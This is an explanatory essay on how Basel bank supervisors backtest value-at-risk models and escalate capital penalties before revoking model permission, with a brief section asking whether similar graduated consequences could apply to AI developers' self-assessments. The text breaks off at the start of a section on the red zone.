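# Graduated penalties before revocation in Basel backtesting, and whether they would suit AI developers

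## Why regulators let banks measure their own risk, and how they check the result

In bank regulation, backtesting means comparing a bank's past risk forecasts with the profits and losses that followed. Supervisors apply it to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against trading losses. When losses exceed the forecasts too often, the supervisor raises the bank's capital requirement in steps, with larger increases for more misses, and in the worst cases forbids the bank to use the model. The standards come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of bank supervisors that the central-bank governors of the Group of Ten countries set up in 1975, with a secretariat at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel. The Committee has no direct power over banks, so national authorities write its standards into their own rules.

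Capital is the part of a bank's funding that can absorb losses, chiefly the money shareholders put in and the profits the bank has kept. A bank must repay its depositors even when its traders lose money, but it does not have to repay its shareholders, so a bank with more capital can lose more before its depositors are in danger. The Capital Accord of July 1988 introduced an international minimum to cover credit risk, the danger that borrowers fail to pay. The Basel Committee's *Amendment to the capital accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) extended it to market risk, the danger that the shares, bonds, currencies and derivatives a bank holds will fall in price.

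### Value at risk in one example

To set capital against falling prices, someone has to estimate how much a bank might lose. In the 1990s, large trading banks were increasingly using a measure called value at risk, or VaR, for this.

Suppose a bank's model takes the portfolio that the traders hold tonight and works out what it would have gained or lost on each of the past 400 trading days. The ten worst results, in millions of dollars, are losses of 30, 18, 14, 11, 10, 9, 8, 8, 6 and 6. On four of the 400 days, which is 1% of them, the loss was larger than $10 million. The one-day VaR at the 99% level is therefore $10 million: the loss that the bank should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. The 99% is the model's target coverage, the share of days on which the loss should stay within the VaR. (Other models simulate thousands of random price moves, or assume that price changes follow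 a bell curve, but the figure that comes out has the same meaning.)

The size of the losses on the four worst days doesn't affect this calculation as long as they remain the four worst. If the worst loss had been $130 million instead of $30 million, the VaR would still be $10 million.

The Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) sets out the rule for turning VaR into capital. Each day, a bank had to calculate its 99% VaR for price moves over ten trading days, using at least one year of data. Its capital requirement was the higher of the previous day's VaR and three times the average VaR of the preceding 60 business days. Banks could scale up a one-day VaR to ten days, usually by multiplying it by the square root of ten, about 3.16. The bank in the example therefore has a ten-day VaR of roughly $32 million and, if its portfolio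 stays much the same for 60 days, a capital requirement of roughly $95 million. The previous day's VaR sets the requirement only if it suddenly jumps to more than three times the recent average.

Banks disliked the multiplier of three. According to the Federal Register's *Risk-Based Capital Standards* (1996), many of those that wrote to the US authorities thought a multiplier of one would be enough, and most of these complained that nobody had properly explained why it should be higher. The Basel Committee answered that a daily estimate has to be turned into a cushion against losses that build up over a long bad period. It also pointed to known weaknesses in the models: extreme price moves happen more often than the bell curve predicts ("fat tails"), volatility can change abruptly, which makes last year a poor guide to next month, and models generally start from end-of-day positions and miss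 trading during the day. These are good reasons for a multiplier above one, but not for three in particular, which the Committee presented as a judgement made in light of the other settings.

### Permission to use a model

Before a bank can set its capital at three times its own VaR, it needs model permission, meaning its supervisor's explicit approval to calculate capital with its own model. For approval, the current general provisions of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* require a conceptually sound risk-management system, enough skilled staff in trading, risk control and audit, regular stress tests, and a record of reasonable accuracy. The risk-control unit must be independent of the traders, and another unit, separate from the one that built the model, must validate the model at least once a year. Supervisors may also require a period of live monitoring before the bank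 can use the model to calculate capital.

A bank without permission to use its own risk model uses the standardised approach, in which the regulator supplies the formula. In the current version, the bank estimates how much the value of its holdings would change for a small move in each price or rate on a prescribed list, multiplies each result by a weight the regulator has fixed, and combines them by a set method. This leaves the bank far less room for judgement than using its own model would.

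The Committee first proposed a standardised formula, in April 1993, and early drafts of the market-risk rules did not let banks use their own models. The industry asked for that option, and the Committee proposed it in April 1995. One argument for it was that models could be more accurate. A formula that adds the charge for shares to the charge for bonds treats the two as if they would always fall together, whereas a model can account for days when a gain on one offsets a loss on the other. The other argument was that banks would have a reason to keep improving their models if a better model meant a fairer requirement.

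At first, it was unclear whether using a model would also lower a bank's capital requirement. A few of the banks that wrote to the US authorities expected the models approach to require more capital than the formula, but they were commenting on the 1995 proposal, which made banks add up separate VaRs for interest rates, shares, currencies and commodities. The final version let banks count offsetting movements across those categories if the supervisor was satisfied with how they measured them. In December the Basel Committee (1996) reported estimates from the actual portfolios of a number of major banks, in which the models approach generally gave the lower charge. The Committee was content with this because it saw the lower charge as recognition of diversification and an incentive to build sound models. A bank that loses permission to use its model therefore usually faces a higher charge.

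### Why the result needs a check from outside

The weakness of this arrangement is that a bank can lower its capital requirement by building a model that understates its risk. In the example, if the model gives a one-day VaR of $8 million when the right figure is $10 million, the requirement falls from about $95 million to about $76 million, and the bank can hold about $19 million less capital against the same portfolio.

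A bank's VaR can be too low without anyone cheating. A model that learns from an unusually calm year will give a low VaR, as the Committee acknowledged when it set the one-year minimum for data. So will a model that leaves out a price the portfolio depends on. Because a low VaR reduces the capital a bank must hold, the bank has less reason to look for errors that lower it than for errors that raise it. The multiplier of three does not help, because it applies equally to careful and careless banks. The conditions for permission do help, but they mostly concern the bank's staff and procedures, and a well-staffed bank can still have a VaR that is too low.

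Backtesting lets the supervisor check the figure without rebuilding the model. It compares the VaR that the model gave before each trading day with the profit or loss the bank then made. A day on which the loss exceeded the VaR is an exception. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) explains that over 200 trading days, a 99% VaR should cover 198 of the results and leave two exceptions. Two or three exceptions are therefore no cause for concern, but fifteen almost certainly mean that the model is faulty. The check uses the one-day VaR rather than the ten-day one because a large bank trades so much over ten days that its portfolio is no longer the one it measured.

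The bank supplies both numbers, but the second comes from market prices and the bank's own trading accounts, and the people who run the risk model don't decide it. Many banks were already making the comparison for their own purposes, and the Committee took its method from them.

The supervisor looks at the number of exceptions in the latest 250 trading days, about a year, and usually does nothing. If the number is high enough to raise doubts, the supervisor makes the bank hold more capital by adding a "plus factor" to the multiplier, which under the 1996 rules could rise from three to as much as four. Before that happens, the bank often gets a chance to show that its exceptions were bad luck. In the most serious cases the supervisor can disallow the model. The Committee sorted the possible counts into a green zone (up to four exceptions), a yellow zone (five to nine) and a red zone (ten or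 more), and set out in advance which response each would normally bring.

The Committee acknowledged that a year contains too few days to separate good models from bad ones cleanly, and that any cut-off strict enough to catch most bad models will also catch some good ones. It went ahead because it thought a clear framework, "though limited and imperfect", was better than leaving everything to the supervisor's judgement or having no incentive at all. A few banks that wrote to the US authorities questioned whether backtesting results should affect capital. Without that link, though, a bank whose model understated its risk would keep its lower capital requirement even after it learned of the problem from backtesting.

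### From 1996 to the present standard

The market-risk rules were to take effect by the end of 1997, with the first formal count of exceptions a year later, and they changed little until the financial crisis. From mid-2007, most banks' trading losses were well above the minimum capital that the rules had required. The Basel Committee responded in July 2009 with *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework*. The main addition for banks with models was stressed VaR. A bank calculates VaR for its present portfolio a second time, using a year of data from a period of significant losses, and holds capital against both figures, so that a calm recent year can no longer lower the whole requirement.

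Stressed VaR, like ordinary VaR, ignores the size of losses beyond its cutoff, so a bank could still take on positions that lose a great deal once in 200 days without changing either number. The Basel Committee's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) describes this as a perverse incentive. In January 2016 the Committee replaced both measures with expected shortfall at the 97.5% level, which is the average of the worst 2.5% of outcomes. In the example, the worst 2.5% of 400 days are the ten losses listed above, and their average is $12 million. If the worst loss were $130 million instead of $30 million, expected shortfall would rise to $22 million, while the 99% VaR would stay at $10 million.

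The Committee revised this standard in January 2019, and after two postponements its text took effect on 1 January 2023. A bank must now calculate expected shortfall as if the worst twelve months for its portfolio, in a record reaching back at least to 2007, were happening again. Because this figure already accounts for stress, the multiplier is lower, at 1.5 before any plus factor. Supervisors used to grant or withdraw permission to use a model for a whole bank at once. When a model performed badly, they found it hard to move the bank to the standardised approach quickly, since its capital requirement could rise sharply. They now decide trading desk by trading desk. Under the Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for market risk* (RWA stands for risk-weighted assets, the total against which supervisors measure a bank's capital), a bank that uses a model for any desk must also calculate the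 standardised figure for all of them, so the fallback requirement is known in advance.

The current backtesting chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* still has the bank compare its daily results with a one-day 99% VaR, and the number of exceptions still determines the plus factor. VaR suits backtesting because each day's loss either exceeds it or does not. Expected shortfall is an average of rare losses, which no single day can confirm or refute. Because the backtest uses VaR, supervisors no longer test the number that sets the capital. The capital calculation chapter of *Internal models approach* specifies that the VaR for the backtest comes from recent data and the expected shortfall from the stress period. An acceptable count of exceptions is therefore evidence that the model handles ordinary days properly, but only indirect evidence about the days the capital is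 meant to cover.

### The parallel question for AI developers

Companies that develop the most capable AI systems also judge the risks of their own products. In a safety framework, a developer states in advance which capabilities it would consider dangerous and what safeguards it would then put in place. In a system card, usually published with a new model, it describes its tests and conclusions. In a risk report, it argues how much danger remains once the safeguards are working. Each of these documents contains a self-assessment, the developer's own judgement of how dangerous its system is and whether its safeguards suffice.

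A trading bank finds out within a day whether its loss exceeded its forecast, and it knows in advance roughly what a year of bad forecasts will cost. When an AI developer's self-assessment proves wrong, a regulator could let the developer correct the document and carry on, or withdraw permission to develop or release the system. It could also do what bank supervisors do and impose increasingly serious consequences for errors before withdrawing permission.

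## How exceptions are counted and where the zones begin

A bank records an exception whenever a day's loss exceeds the one-day 99% VaR from the evening before. Under the Basel Committee's 1996 framework, the formal count is quarterly and covers the latest 250 trading days. An exception therefore stays in the count for about four reviews and then drops out, whether or not the bank has changed its model. Under the Committee's current rules, a day also counts as an exception if the bank is missing either the VaR or the profit figure, so missing data can't lower the count.

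### Which profit or loss to compare

The VaR covers only the positions held overnight, so the profit or loss in the bank's accounts comes partly from positions the model did not include.

Suppose the VaR is $10 million. The positions held overnight lose $6 million, and the traders lose another $5 million on something they bought and sold during the day. The accounts show a loss of $11 million, which is an exception, although the model's estimate for the overnight positions was fine. Gains made during the day can also hide an exception. If the overnight positions lose $11 million and the traders make $2 million during the day, the accounts show a loss of $9 million and no exception, even though the VaR was too low.

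Fees distort the comparison more consistently. Commissions of about $1 million a day raise a bank's result by that amount every day. VaR models usually leave fees out, so a VaR that is $1 million too low can go unnoticed for years.

In 1996 the Basel Committee considered two ways to measure the daily result. Actual profit and loss includes the day's trading. Hypothetical profit and loss is what the bank would have made or lost if it had kept the previous evening's positions unchanged, so it is the cleaner test of the VaR calculation. Some people argued for actual results because they are what the bank gains or loses, and a model can correctly measure the risk of fixed positions and still miss much of the trading risk. The Committee urged banks to develop both tests and left national supervisors to decide how to weigh them.

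The present rules require banks to backtest against both actual and hypothetical profit and loss, excluding fees and commissions from each. Supervisors count the exceptions for each measure separately and use the larger total, so a bank with four actual and six hypothetical exceptions has six.

Banks hold separate capital against prices that have too little market data to model. If such a price causes an exception, the bank may leave the exception out of the count as long as the separate capital for that price is larger than the whole day's loss and the supervisor does not object. The Basel Committee gives the example of a trading desk with a loss of €1.5 million, a VaR of €1 million and separate capital of €0.8 million. The separate capital would cover the excess over the VaR, but it is less than the full loss, so the exception still counts.

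### Deriving the boundaries

Suppose a model is exactly right, so that every day has a 1% chance of being an exception, whatever happened on the other days. The chance of any particular year with k exceptions in it is then 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ. There are many such years, because the k exceptions can fall on different days, and C(250, k) is the number of ways to place them. The chance of exactly k exceptions is therefore

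P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

The binomial formula gives a probability of 0.99²⁵⁰, or 8.1%, for no exceptions, and 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4% for one, two, three and four exceptions. These add up to 89.2%, so an accurate model produces five or more exceptions 10.8% of the time.

The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, which still prints the probabilities from 1996, explains how the boundaries follow from this. The yellow zone begins at the smallest number of exceptions that an accurate model would stay at or below at least 95% of the time. The probability of four or fewer exceptions is 89.22% and the probability of five or fewer is 95.88%, so yellow begins at five. The red zone uses the same rule with 99.99%. The probability of nine or fewer is 99.97%, just below the threshold, so red begins at ten. An accurate model produces ten or more exceptions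 about 0.03% of the time.

Under this rule, 10.8% of accurate models end up in the yellow zone, not the 5% that the 95% threshold might suggest. This is because a year with exactly five exceptions counts towards the 95.88% and is also in the yellow zone. For fewer than 5% of accurate models to leave the green zone, the Committee would have had to start the yellow zone at six exceptions, which an accurate model reaches 4.1% of the time.

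Using the larger of the two counts raises the chance of reaching five exceptions a little further, because the formula covers only one series of results. The chance would stay at 10.8% if the actual and hypothetical results always produced exceptions on the same days, and would be about 20% if the two were independent. Both depend heavily on the same overnight positions, so for most banks the true figure is probably much closer to 10.8%.

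The Basel Committee used the same formula to calculate how often inaccurate models, with a 2%, 3%, 4% or 5% chance of an exception each day, would land in each zone.

| True coverage | Exceptions expected in 250 days | Green (0–4) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
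| 96% | 10 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model with 97% coverage has three times as many exceptions as it should, yet it stays green about one year in eight and reaches red only about one year in five. A model with 98% coverage stays green almost half the time.

If daily results follow a bell curve, a bank whose model covers 97% of days instead of 99% reports a VaR about a fifth too low, because a 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations and a 97% VaR is 1.88. Its capital requirement is also about a fifth too low until a plus factor raises it.

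Fat tails make an understated VaR harder to catch, because when a few losses are very large, a substantial change in the VaR changes the exception count only slightly. The portfolio in the previous section had a correct VaR of $10 million. If the bank had reported $8 million, also a fifth too low, its loss would have exceeded the VaR on six of the 400 days rather than four. That is 98.5% coverage, and a model with 98.5% coverage stays in the green zone in about two years out of three.

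### Why the Committee rejected a single threshold

A backtest can flag an accurate model (a type 1 error) or pass an inaccurate one (a type 2 error). Anyone who sets a single number of exceptions as the limit for an acceptable model has to trade one error against the other.

If supervisors rejected every model with at least one exception, they would almost never miss a bad model, but they would reject 91.9% of accurate ones. Raising the threshold to five exceptions cuts false alarms to 10.8%, but the test then misses 12.8% of models with 97% coverage and 43.9% of those with 98% coverage. A threshold of seven cuts false alarms to 1.4%, but 37.5% of models with 97% coverage pass. A threshold of ten almost eliminates false alarms, but 77.9% of models with 97% coverage pass, so the test catches few models except very bad ones.

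No number between these solves the problem, because over 250 days the results of good and bad models overlap too much. A longer record would help. Over 1,000 days, the Committee's 95% rule would start the yellow zone at 15 exceptions. An accurate model would reach 15 about 8% of the time, and a model with 97% coverage would stay below 15 less than 0.1% of the time. But 1,000 trading days is four years, and in that time the bank would have changed its portfolio many times and probably also the model being tested. The Committee wanted as many observations as possible but also wanted to test regularly, so it settled on a year of data with a review every quarter.

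It then used two limits instead of one. Below five exceptions, the supervisor normally does nothing. At ten or more, the model is so unlikely to be accurate that the supervisor presumes something is wrong. Between those limits, the count alone cannot show whether the model is accurate, so the supervisor should ask the bank for more information about it before acting. The bank might, for example, backtest separate parts of its trading business, which can trace a problem to one unit, or test its VaR at other confidence levels.

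If supervisors could only withdraw permission, they would want a limit high enough that they almost never punished an accurate model, and the table shows that most moderately bad models would then stay under that limit. A milder response at five exceptions lets supervisors act on weaker evidence, because a mistake does the bank less harm.

The false-alarm rate of 10.8% applies to a single count of 250 days, but supervisors keep counting for as long as the bank has permission. Even if they looked only once a year, an accurate model would have about a 68% chance of landing in the yellow zone at least once in ten years. With four overlapping counts a year, the chance is higher. A bank that stays on the models approach for long enough should expect to reach the yellow zone through bad luck, even if its model is accurate.

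### What the count leaves out

If the VaR was $10 million, a loss of $10.1 million and a loss of $130 million each count as one exception. The Basel Committee told supervisors that losses far above the VaR deserve more concern than losses slightly above it, but left that to their judgement.

The count also doesn't depend on when exceptions happen. The binomial formula multiplies the daily chances together, which is valid only if an exception on one day doesn't change the chance of one on another. This can hold even if daily losses aren't independent. Markets have calm and turbulent periods, and a good model raises its VaR when turbulence begins, so the chance of an exception stays at 1% each day. A model that reacts slowly will have too few exceptions in calm months and too many in turbulent ones.

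Suppose such a model has a 0.2% chance of an exception on each of 225 calm days and an 8% chance on each of 25 turbulent ones. It should produce about 0.45 exceptions in the calm period and 2 in the turbulent one. The total of 2.45 is almost the same as for an accurate model. The bank will usually be in the green zone, even though its losses exceed VaR eight times as often as they should in the turbulent weeks, when VaR matters most.

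Clustering can also produce the opposite mistake, because exceptions that share a single cause, such as a sudden rise in volatility, can accumulate within weeks and give a reasonable model ten exceptions much more often than 0.03% of the time. The Committee recognised this and allowed for a different response in extraordinary circumstances, when a major change in markets explains the exceptions.

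### Tests that would replace or supplement the count

In *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (2005), Sean Campbell, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, distinguished two properties that a VaR backtest can check. Unconditional coverage means that exceptions happen as often as they should over the whole period, and independence means that they don't cluster. The Basel count checks only unconditional coverage.

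So does the best-known alternative, from Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*. It compares how well two explanations fit the year: that the true daily chance of an exception is 1%, or that it equals the share of days on which the bank actually had one. With x exceptions in 250 days, the test statistic is

LR = 2 × ln [ (x/250)ˣ × (1 − x/250)²⁵⁰⁻ˣ ÷ (0.01ˣ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ˣ) ]

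The statistic is zero when the two rates are equal and grows as they move apart. In a long record, an accurate model gives a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so 3.84 is the usual limit. Over 250 days, a model with six exceptions scores 3.6 and passes, while one with seven scores 5.5 and fails. A model with no exceptions scores 5.0 and also fails, because the test is designed to detect models that overstate risk as well as those that understate it.

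Bank supervisors would gain little from this. They mainly worry about VaR that is too low, and an accurate model has no exceptions in 8.1% of years. Moving the limit from five to seven would let 37.5% of models with 97% coverage pass. The difficulty is the small number of exceptions, and collecting more of them helps more than refining the formula for the same count. In the master's thesis *Backtesting Value-at-Risk Models*, Nieppola (2009) backtested a Finnish institutional investor's model over 250 days and advised against high confidence levels for backtesting. A 95% VaR should produce 12.5 exceptions a year, compared with 2.5 at 99%. The Basel Committee knew that the 99% level was harder to estimate reliably, but wanted the test to use the level that set the capital.

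Christoffersen (1998) argued in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, the standard reference on clustering of exceptions, that checking average coverage alone is not enough when volatility changes over time. The paper's test compares how often exceptions occur on days that follow an exception and on days that don't. If the model is keeping up with changes in volatility, the two rates should be about the same.

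Suppose two banks each had four exceptions last year. At the first, the exceptions were months apart. At the second, they fell on four successive days, so three of the four days after an exception were exceptions themselves, compared with one of the other 245 days. The independence part of the test gives about 0.1 for the first bank and 23 for the second, again with a limit of 3.84. The Basel count puts both banks in the green zone, with no penalty. Adding this test would therefore let supervisors question a model before it had produced enough exceptions for a penalty.

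The test compares only neighbouring days, so a model with exceptions on Monday, Wednesday and Friday of the same week could pass. Christoffersen and Pelletier (2003), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, found that the existing tests had relatively little power, meaning that they often missed faulty models, and proposed looking at the number of days between exceptions instead. If a 99% VaR model is correct, the gap should average 100 days, and the chance of an exception on any given day should not depend on how long ago the last one occurred. A run of short gaps followed by a very long one is a sign of clustering even if no two exceptions are on successive days.

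Other tests take account of the size of losses. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) uses several VaR levels at once. With two levels, for example 97.5% and 98.75%, each day's loss is below both figures, between them, or above both. If most of a model's exceptions are above both figures, it is underestimating the most serious losses, even if the total number of exceptions looks right. The paper reports that using more than two levels improves considerably on the simple count, and it keeps the Basel traffic lights by applying the same 95% and 99.99% limits to the new statistic. A supervisor could adopt the test without changing the zones or the way penalties work.

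### Evidence that accumulates day by day

Repeated counting gives even an accurate bank a false alarm sooner or later. *E-backtesting* (Wang, Wang and Ziegel, 2025) addresses this problem by treating the backtest as a series of bets against the bank's model. The supervisor starts with an imaginary $1 and each day stakes a small part of it on an exception. For a 99% VaR, the bet pays 100 times the stake if there is an exception and nothing if there isn't. If the model is accurate, exceptions have a 1% chance of occurring, so the bet breaks even on average. The supervisor can expect to make money only if exceptions are more frequent than the bank has claimed.

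With a constant stake of 1%, each quiet day multiplies the money by 0.99 and each exception multiplies it by 1.99. After 250 days, four exceptions leave $1.32, five leave $2.66, six leave $5.35 and seven leave $10.75. The paper uses 2, 5 and 10 as limits for minor, substantial and strong evidence, and under this simple strategy they happen to coincide with five, six and seven exceptions in a year. (The methods that the paper recommends adjust the stake as data come in.)

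Speed matters more. If all five exceptions fall within the first 30 days, the money reaches about $24, well above the limit for strong evidence, while the Basel count has only just put the same bank in the yellow zone. If the supervisor checks at the end of each day, the alarm can go off that evening instead of at the quarterly review.

The supervisor can check every day without making the test less reliable. Under Ville's inequality, if the bank's VaR is never too low, the chance that the money ever reaches $10 is at most 10%, however long the supervisor keeps betting and however often they check. The limit is 20% for $5 and 50% for $2. In simulations of 500 trading days with correct forecasts, Wang and colleagues found lower false alarm rates of 0.2% at $10, 1.7% at $5 and 15.0% at $2.

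The method can also test expected shortfall, which now sets the capital but which the current backtest does not check. Each day the bank reports a VaR and an expected shortfall at the 97.5% level. The bet pays nothing if the loss is below the VaR, and otherwise pays in proportion to the amount by which the loss exceeds it. If the VaR is $8 million and the expected shortfall is $12 million, the bet pays 50 times the stake on a loss of $13 million and 200 times on a loss of $28 million. A bank that is right about how often large losses happen but underestimates their size will eventually fail this test.

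Wang and colleagues used the NASDAQ Composite index from January 2005 onward to test expected shortfall forecasts that assumed bell-curve shocks. With their recommended betting strategy, the evidence reached 2 after 540 trading days, 5 after 610 and 10 after 713. In *ERCIM News* in 2026, Ruodu Wang suggested that a supervisor could keep one curve for each bank, with green for no action, yellow for monitoring, orange for investigation and red for rejection. The supervisor's response would still escalate in steps, but it would depend on accumulated evidence rather than the number of exceptions in the past year.

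The main practical complication is that the bank must report its VaR along with its expected shortfall, and an incorrect VaR can distort the result. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) removes that requirement, but its method accumulates evidence more slowly.

The shortage of data remains a problem. Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026), in *On E-Backtesting*, consider how many days the method needs to detect a given understatement of expected shortfall. Simulations in the original paper suggest that small errors take a long time to find. When the forecasts came from a model that wrongly assumed bell-curve shocks, the 99% VaR test reached the strong-evidence limit within 500 days in 75% of cases, taking 287 days on average. When the forecaster used the correct model but reduced every VaR by 10%, the test reached that limit in only 4.5%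 of cases.

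## From a higher multiplier to loss of the model

When the quarterly count puts a bank in the yellow or red zone, the first consequence is a higher capital requirement. In 1996 the Basel Committee set the multiplier at three for a bank in the green zone and listed a plus factor for each number of exceptions above four. The Committee's present standard applies the multiplier to expected shortfall instead of VaR and starts it at 1.50. The two scales are almost the same in proportion, raising capital by about 13% at five exceptions and by a third, the maximum, at ten.

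| Exceptions in 250 days | Plus factor, 1996 | Multiplier, 1996 | Multiplier now | Rise in capital | Example bank, 1996 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0 | 3.00 | 1.50 | none | $94.9 million |
| 5 | 0.40 | 3.40 | 1.70 | 13% | $107.5 million |
| 6 | 0.50 | 3.50 | 1.76 | 17% | $110.7 million |
| 7 | 0.65 | 3.65 | 1.83 | 22% | $115.4 million |
| 8 | 0.75 | 3.75 | 1.88 | 25% | $118.6 million |
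| 9 | 0.85 | 3.85 | 1.92 | 28% | $121.7 million |
| 10 or more | 1.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 33% | $126.5 million |

The last column is for the bank with a one-day VaR of $10 million and a ten-day VaR of $31.6 million. With five exceptions it must hold $12.6 million more than in the green zone, and with ten, $31.6 million more. The bank keeps this money, but it has to finance more of its trading with shareholders' money and less with borrowing.

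A plus factor lasts as long as the count stays high, so its duration depends on when the exceptions happened. Suppose a bank has one exception in each of February, May, July, September and November. At the December review the count is five, and the multiplier rises to 3.40. By the March review the February exception has dropped out of the count, and the multiplier returns to 3.00 after one quarter. If all five had happened in one week of January, they would have stayed in the count for four reviews, and the bank would have held the extra capital for about a year.

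These increases are the lower part of a ladder, a series of consequences that regulators set in advance and that become more severe as evidence of error grows. In the upper part, either one trading desk or the whole bank loses permission to use the model.

### Where the plus factors come from

The Committee wanted the increase to be large enough to bring a faulty model back to the 99% standard. A bank with five exceptions in 250 days had a VaR that covered its losses on 98% of days. If daily results follow a normal distribution, a VaR that covers 98% of days lies 2.05 standard deviations from the average, and one that covers 99% lies 2.33 away. The bank's VaR must therefore be multiplied by about 1.13 (the Committee gives 1.14). Multiplying the base multiplier of 3 by this factor gives about 3.40, so the plus factor is 0.40.

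For k exceptions, the calculation is

plus factor = 3 × (z₉₉ ÷ z_c − 1), with c = 1 − k/250

where z₉₉ is the number of standard deviations that covers 99% of days and z_c the number that covers the share c that the bank actually achieved. The Committee published the calculation only for five exceptions, but it reproduces the rest of the scale closely.

| Exceptions | Days covered | Ratio to 99% | Plus factor needed | Plus factor, 1996 | Multiplier needed now | Multiplier now |
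|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.0% | 1.13 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| 6 | 97.6% | 1.18 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 7 | 97.2% | 1.22 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| 8 | 96.8% | 1.26 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| 9 | 96.4% | 1.29 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.94 | 1.92 |
| 10 | 96.0% | 1.33 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| 12 | 95.2% | 1.40 | 1.19 | 1.00 | 2.10 | 2.00 |
| 16 | 93.6% | 1.53 | 1.59 | 1.00 | 2.29 | 2.00 |

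This makes the plus factor more a correction than a fine. Suppose the right VaR is $10 million and a bank's model gives $8.83 million, low enough to produce five exceptions in an average year. Its capital requirement is $83.8 million instead of $94.9 million. If five exceptions do occur that year, the multiplier rises to 3.40 and the requirement to $94.9 million, the same as an accurate model would have given, with no charge for the months in which the bank held too little capital.

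The correction is right only if the bank's record is a good guide to its model's accuracy. A bank whose accurate model reaches five exceptions by bad luck holds 13% too much capital for a while, and a faulty model that has a lucky year gets no correction.

The scale also stops at ten exceptions, but the error it corrects can keep growing. If a model's VaR is so low that it produces 16 exceptions a year, the plus factor would have to be about 1.6 to correct it. In the example, the model would report a VaR of about $6.5 million. Even at the highest multiplier, the bank's requirement would be $82.8 million, about $12 million too low. From ten exceptions onward, extra capital alone can't be relied on to make up for the model's error, so the supervisor has to get the bank to repair the model or stop using it.

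Fat tails make the shortfall larger. The Committee warned that with them "larger increases may be required to reach the 99th percentile standard", and said this concern was an important factor in its choice of plus factors. But the 1996 plus factors show little sign of it. None is more than about 0.01 above the result for a normal distribution, and those for six, eight and nine exceptions are below it. Under Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, a common fat-tailed alternative, the same calculation gives a plus factor of about 0.75 at five exceptions, nearly twice the Committee's figure, and about 1.8 at ten.

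The Basel Committee repeats the bell-curve reasoning in its current guidance, although expected shortfall in a period of stress now sets the capital. The reasoning still works if a model understates every loss by the same proportion, because its expected shortfall is then too low by that proportion. It works less well for a model whose only fault is reacting slowly when volatility rises. Such a model has too many exceptions in the recent data that the backtest uses, but its expected shortfall for a fixed period of past stress may be accurate. In that case, the plus factor raises a requirement that was already high enough.

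### Who has to prove what in the yellow zone

Five exceptions are weak evidence against a model. The chance of exactly five in a year is 6.7% if the model is accurate and 17.7% if its coverage is 98%. Suppose nine banks in ten have accurate models and the tenth has a model with 98% coverage. About three in four of the banks with exactly five exceptions would then have accurate models. If supervisors had to prove a model was faulty before raising the multiplier, they would hardly ever succeed at five exceptions.

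The 1996 framework therefore puts the burden of proof on the bank. The Committee wrote that it had "no interest in penalising banks solely for bad luck" and that the increases in the yellow zone were not purely automatic. But the supervisor should presume that the plus factor applies unless the bank can show that its model is fundamentally sound. The bank is in a better position to show this than the supervisor is to disprove it, because the bank has the model, the positions and the trading records.

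The presumption should grow stronger with the number of exceptions, and a bank with nine needs a very good explanation. A model with 97% coverage is only 1.6 times as likely as an accurate one to have exactly five exceptions, but about 140 times as likely to have exactly nine.

The Committee required banks to document and explain every exception, including those in the green zone, and sorted the possible explanations into four classes.

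| Class of explanation | The Committee's examples | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| Basic integrity of the model | The system records an overseas office's positions wrongly; a volatility calculation divides by 250 instead of 225 | Apply the plus factor and have the bank review the model; if the problem is severe, consider disallowing it |
| The model could be more accurate | Too few maturity bands; a missing spread between two interest rates | Accept some of this in every model; apply the plus factor if this bank has more of it than others |
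| Bad luck or unexpected markets | A rare event; higher volatility than the model predicted; prices that did not move together as expected | Expect some of this even from an accurate model |
| Trading during the day | A large, losing change in positions after the bank calculated its VaR | Consider the plus factor |

A serious fault may cause few extra exceptions. Dividing by 250 instead of 225 makes the VaR about 5% too low. Under a normal distribution, that raises the expected number of exceptions from 2.5 to 3.4 a year, and the bank would still be in the green zone about three years out of four. But the Committee put this mistake in the most serious class, presumably because a bank that gets simple arithmetic wrong may have made other mistakes too. A supervisor who looked only at the number of exceptions would treat this bank more leniently than one with a sound model and a run of bad luck.

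The bank supplies the explanations, and it would rather blame the market than its model. The third class makes this easy, because "volatility was higher than the model predicted" is true both of an unforeseeable shock and of a model that took three months to reflect a change in volatility. The Committee considered a higher requirement appropriate when the bank could fix its model, and less so after a burst of volatility that nearly all models would have missed. Supervisors oversee several banks, so they can check whether the others also had exceptions on the same days. They can also consider how well the bank meets the general standards for risk management.

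The wording has since become firmer. In the current chapter on backtesting, the Basel Committee states that the supervisor "will impose" a higher requirement in the yellow zone, and that the number of exceptions should generally inform its size. Banks must still explain each exception, and under the accompanying guidance, supervisors should still encourage a bank to present more information before they act. But the Committee has dropped the four classes and the passage on the burden of proof, which gives the bank fewer grounds for contesting an increase.

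### Ten exceptions, and the exemption for a change in the markets

In the red zone, the supervisor has very little discretion. Under the 1996 framework, the supervisor should automatically raise the multiplier from three to four, investigate the cause and require the bank to start improving the model immediately.

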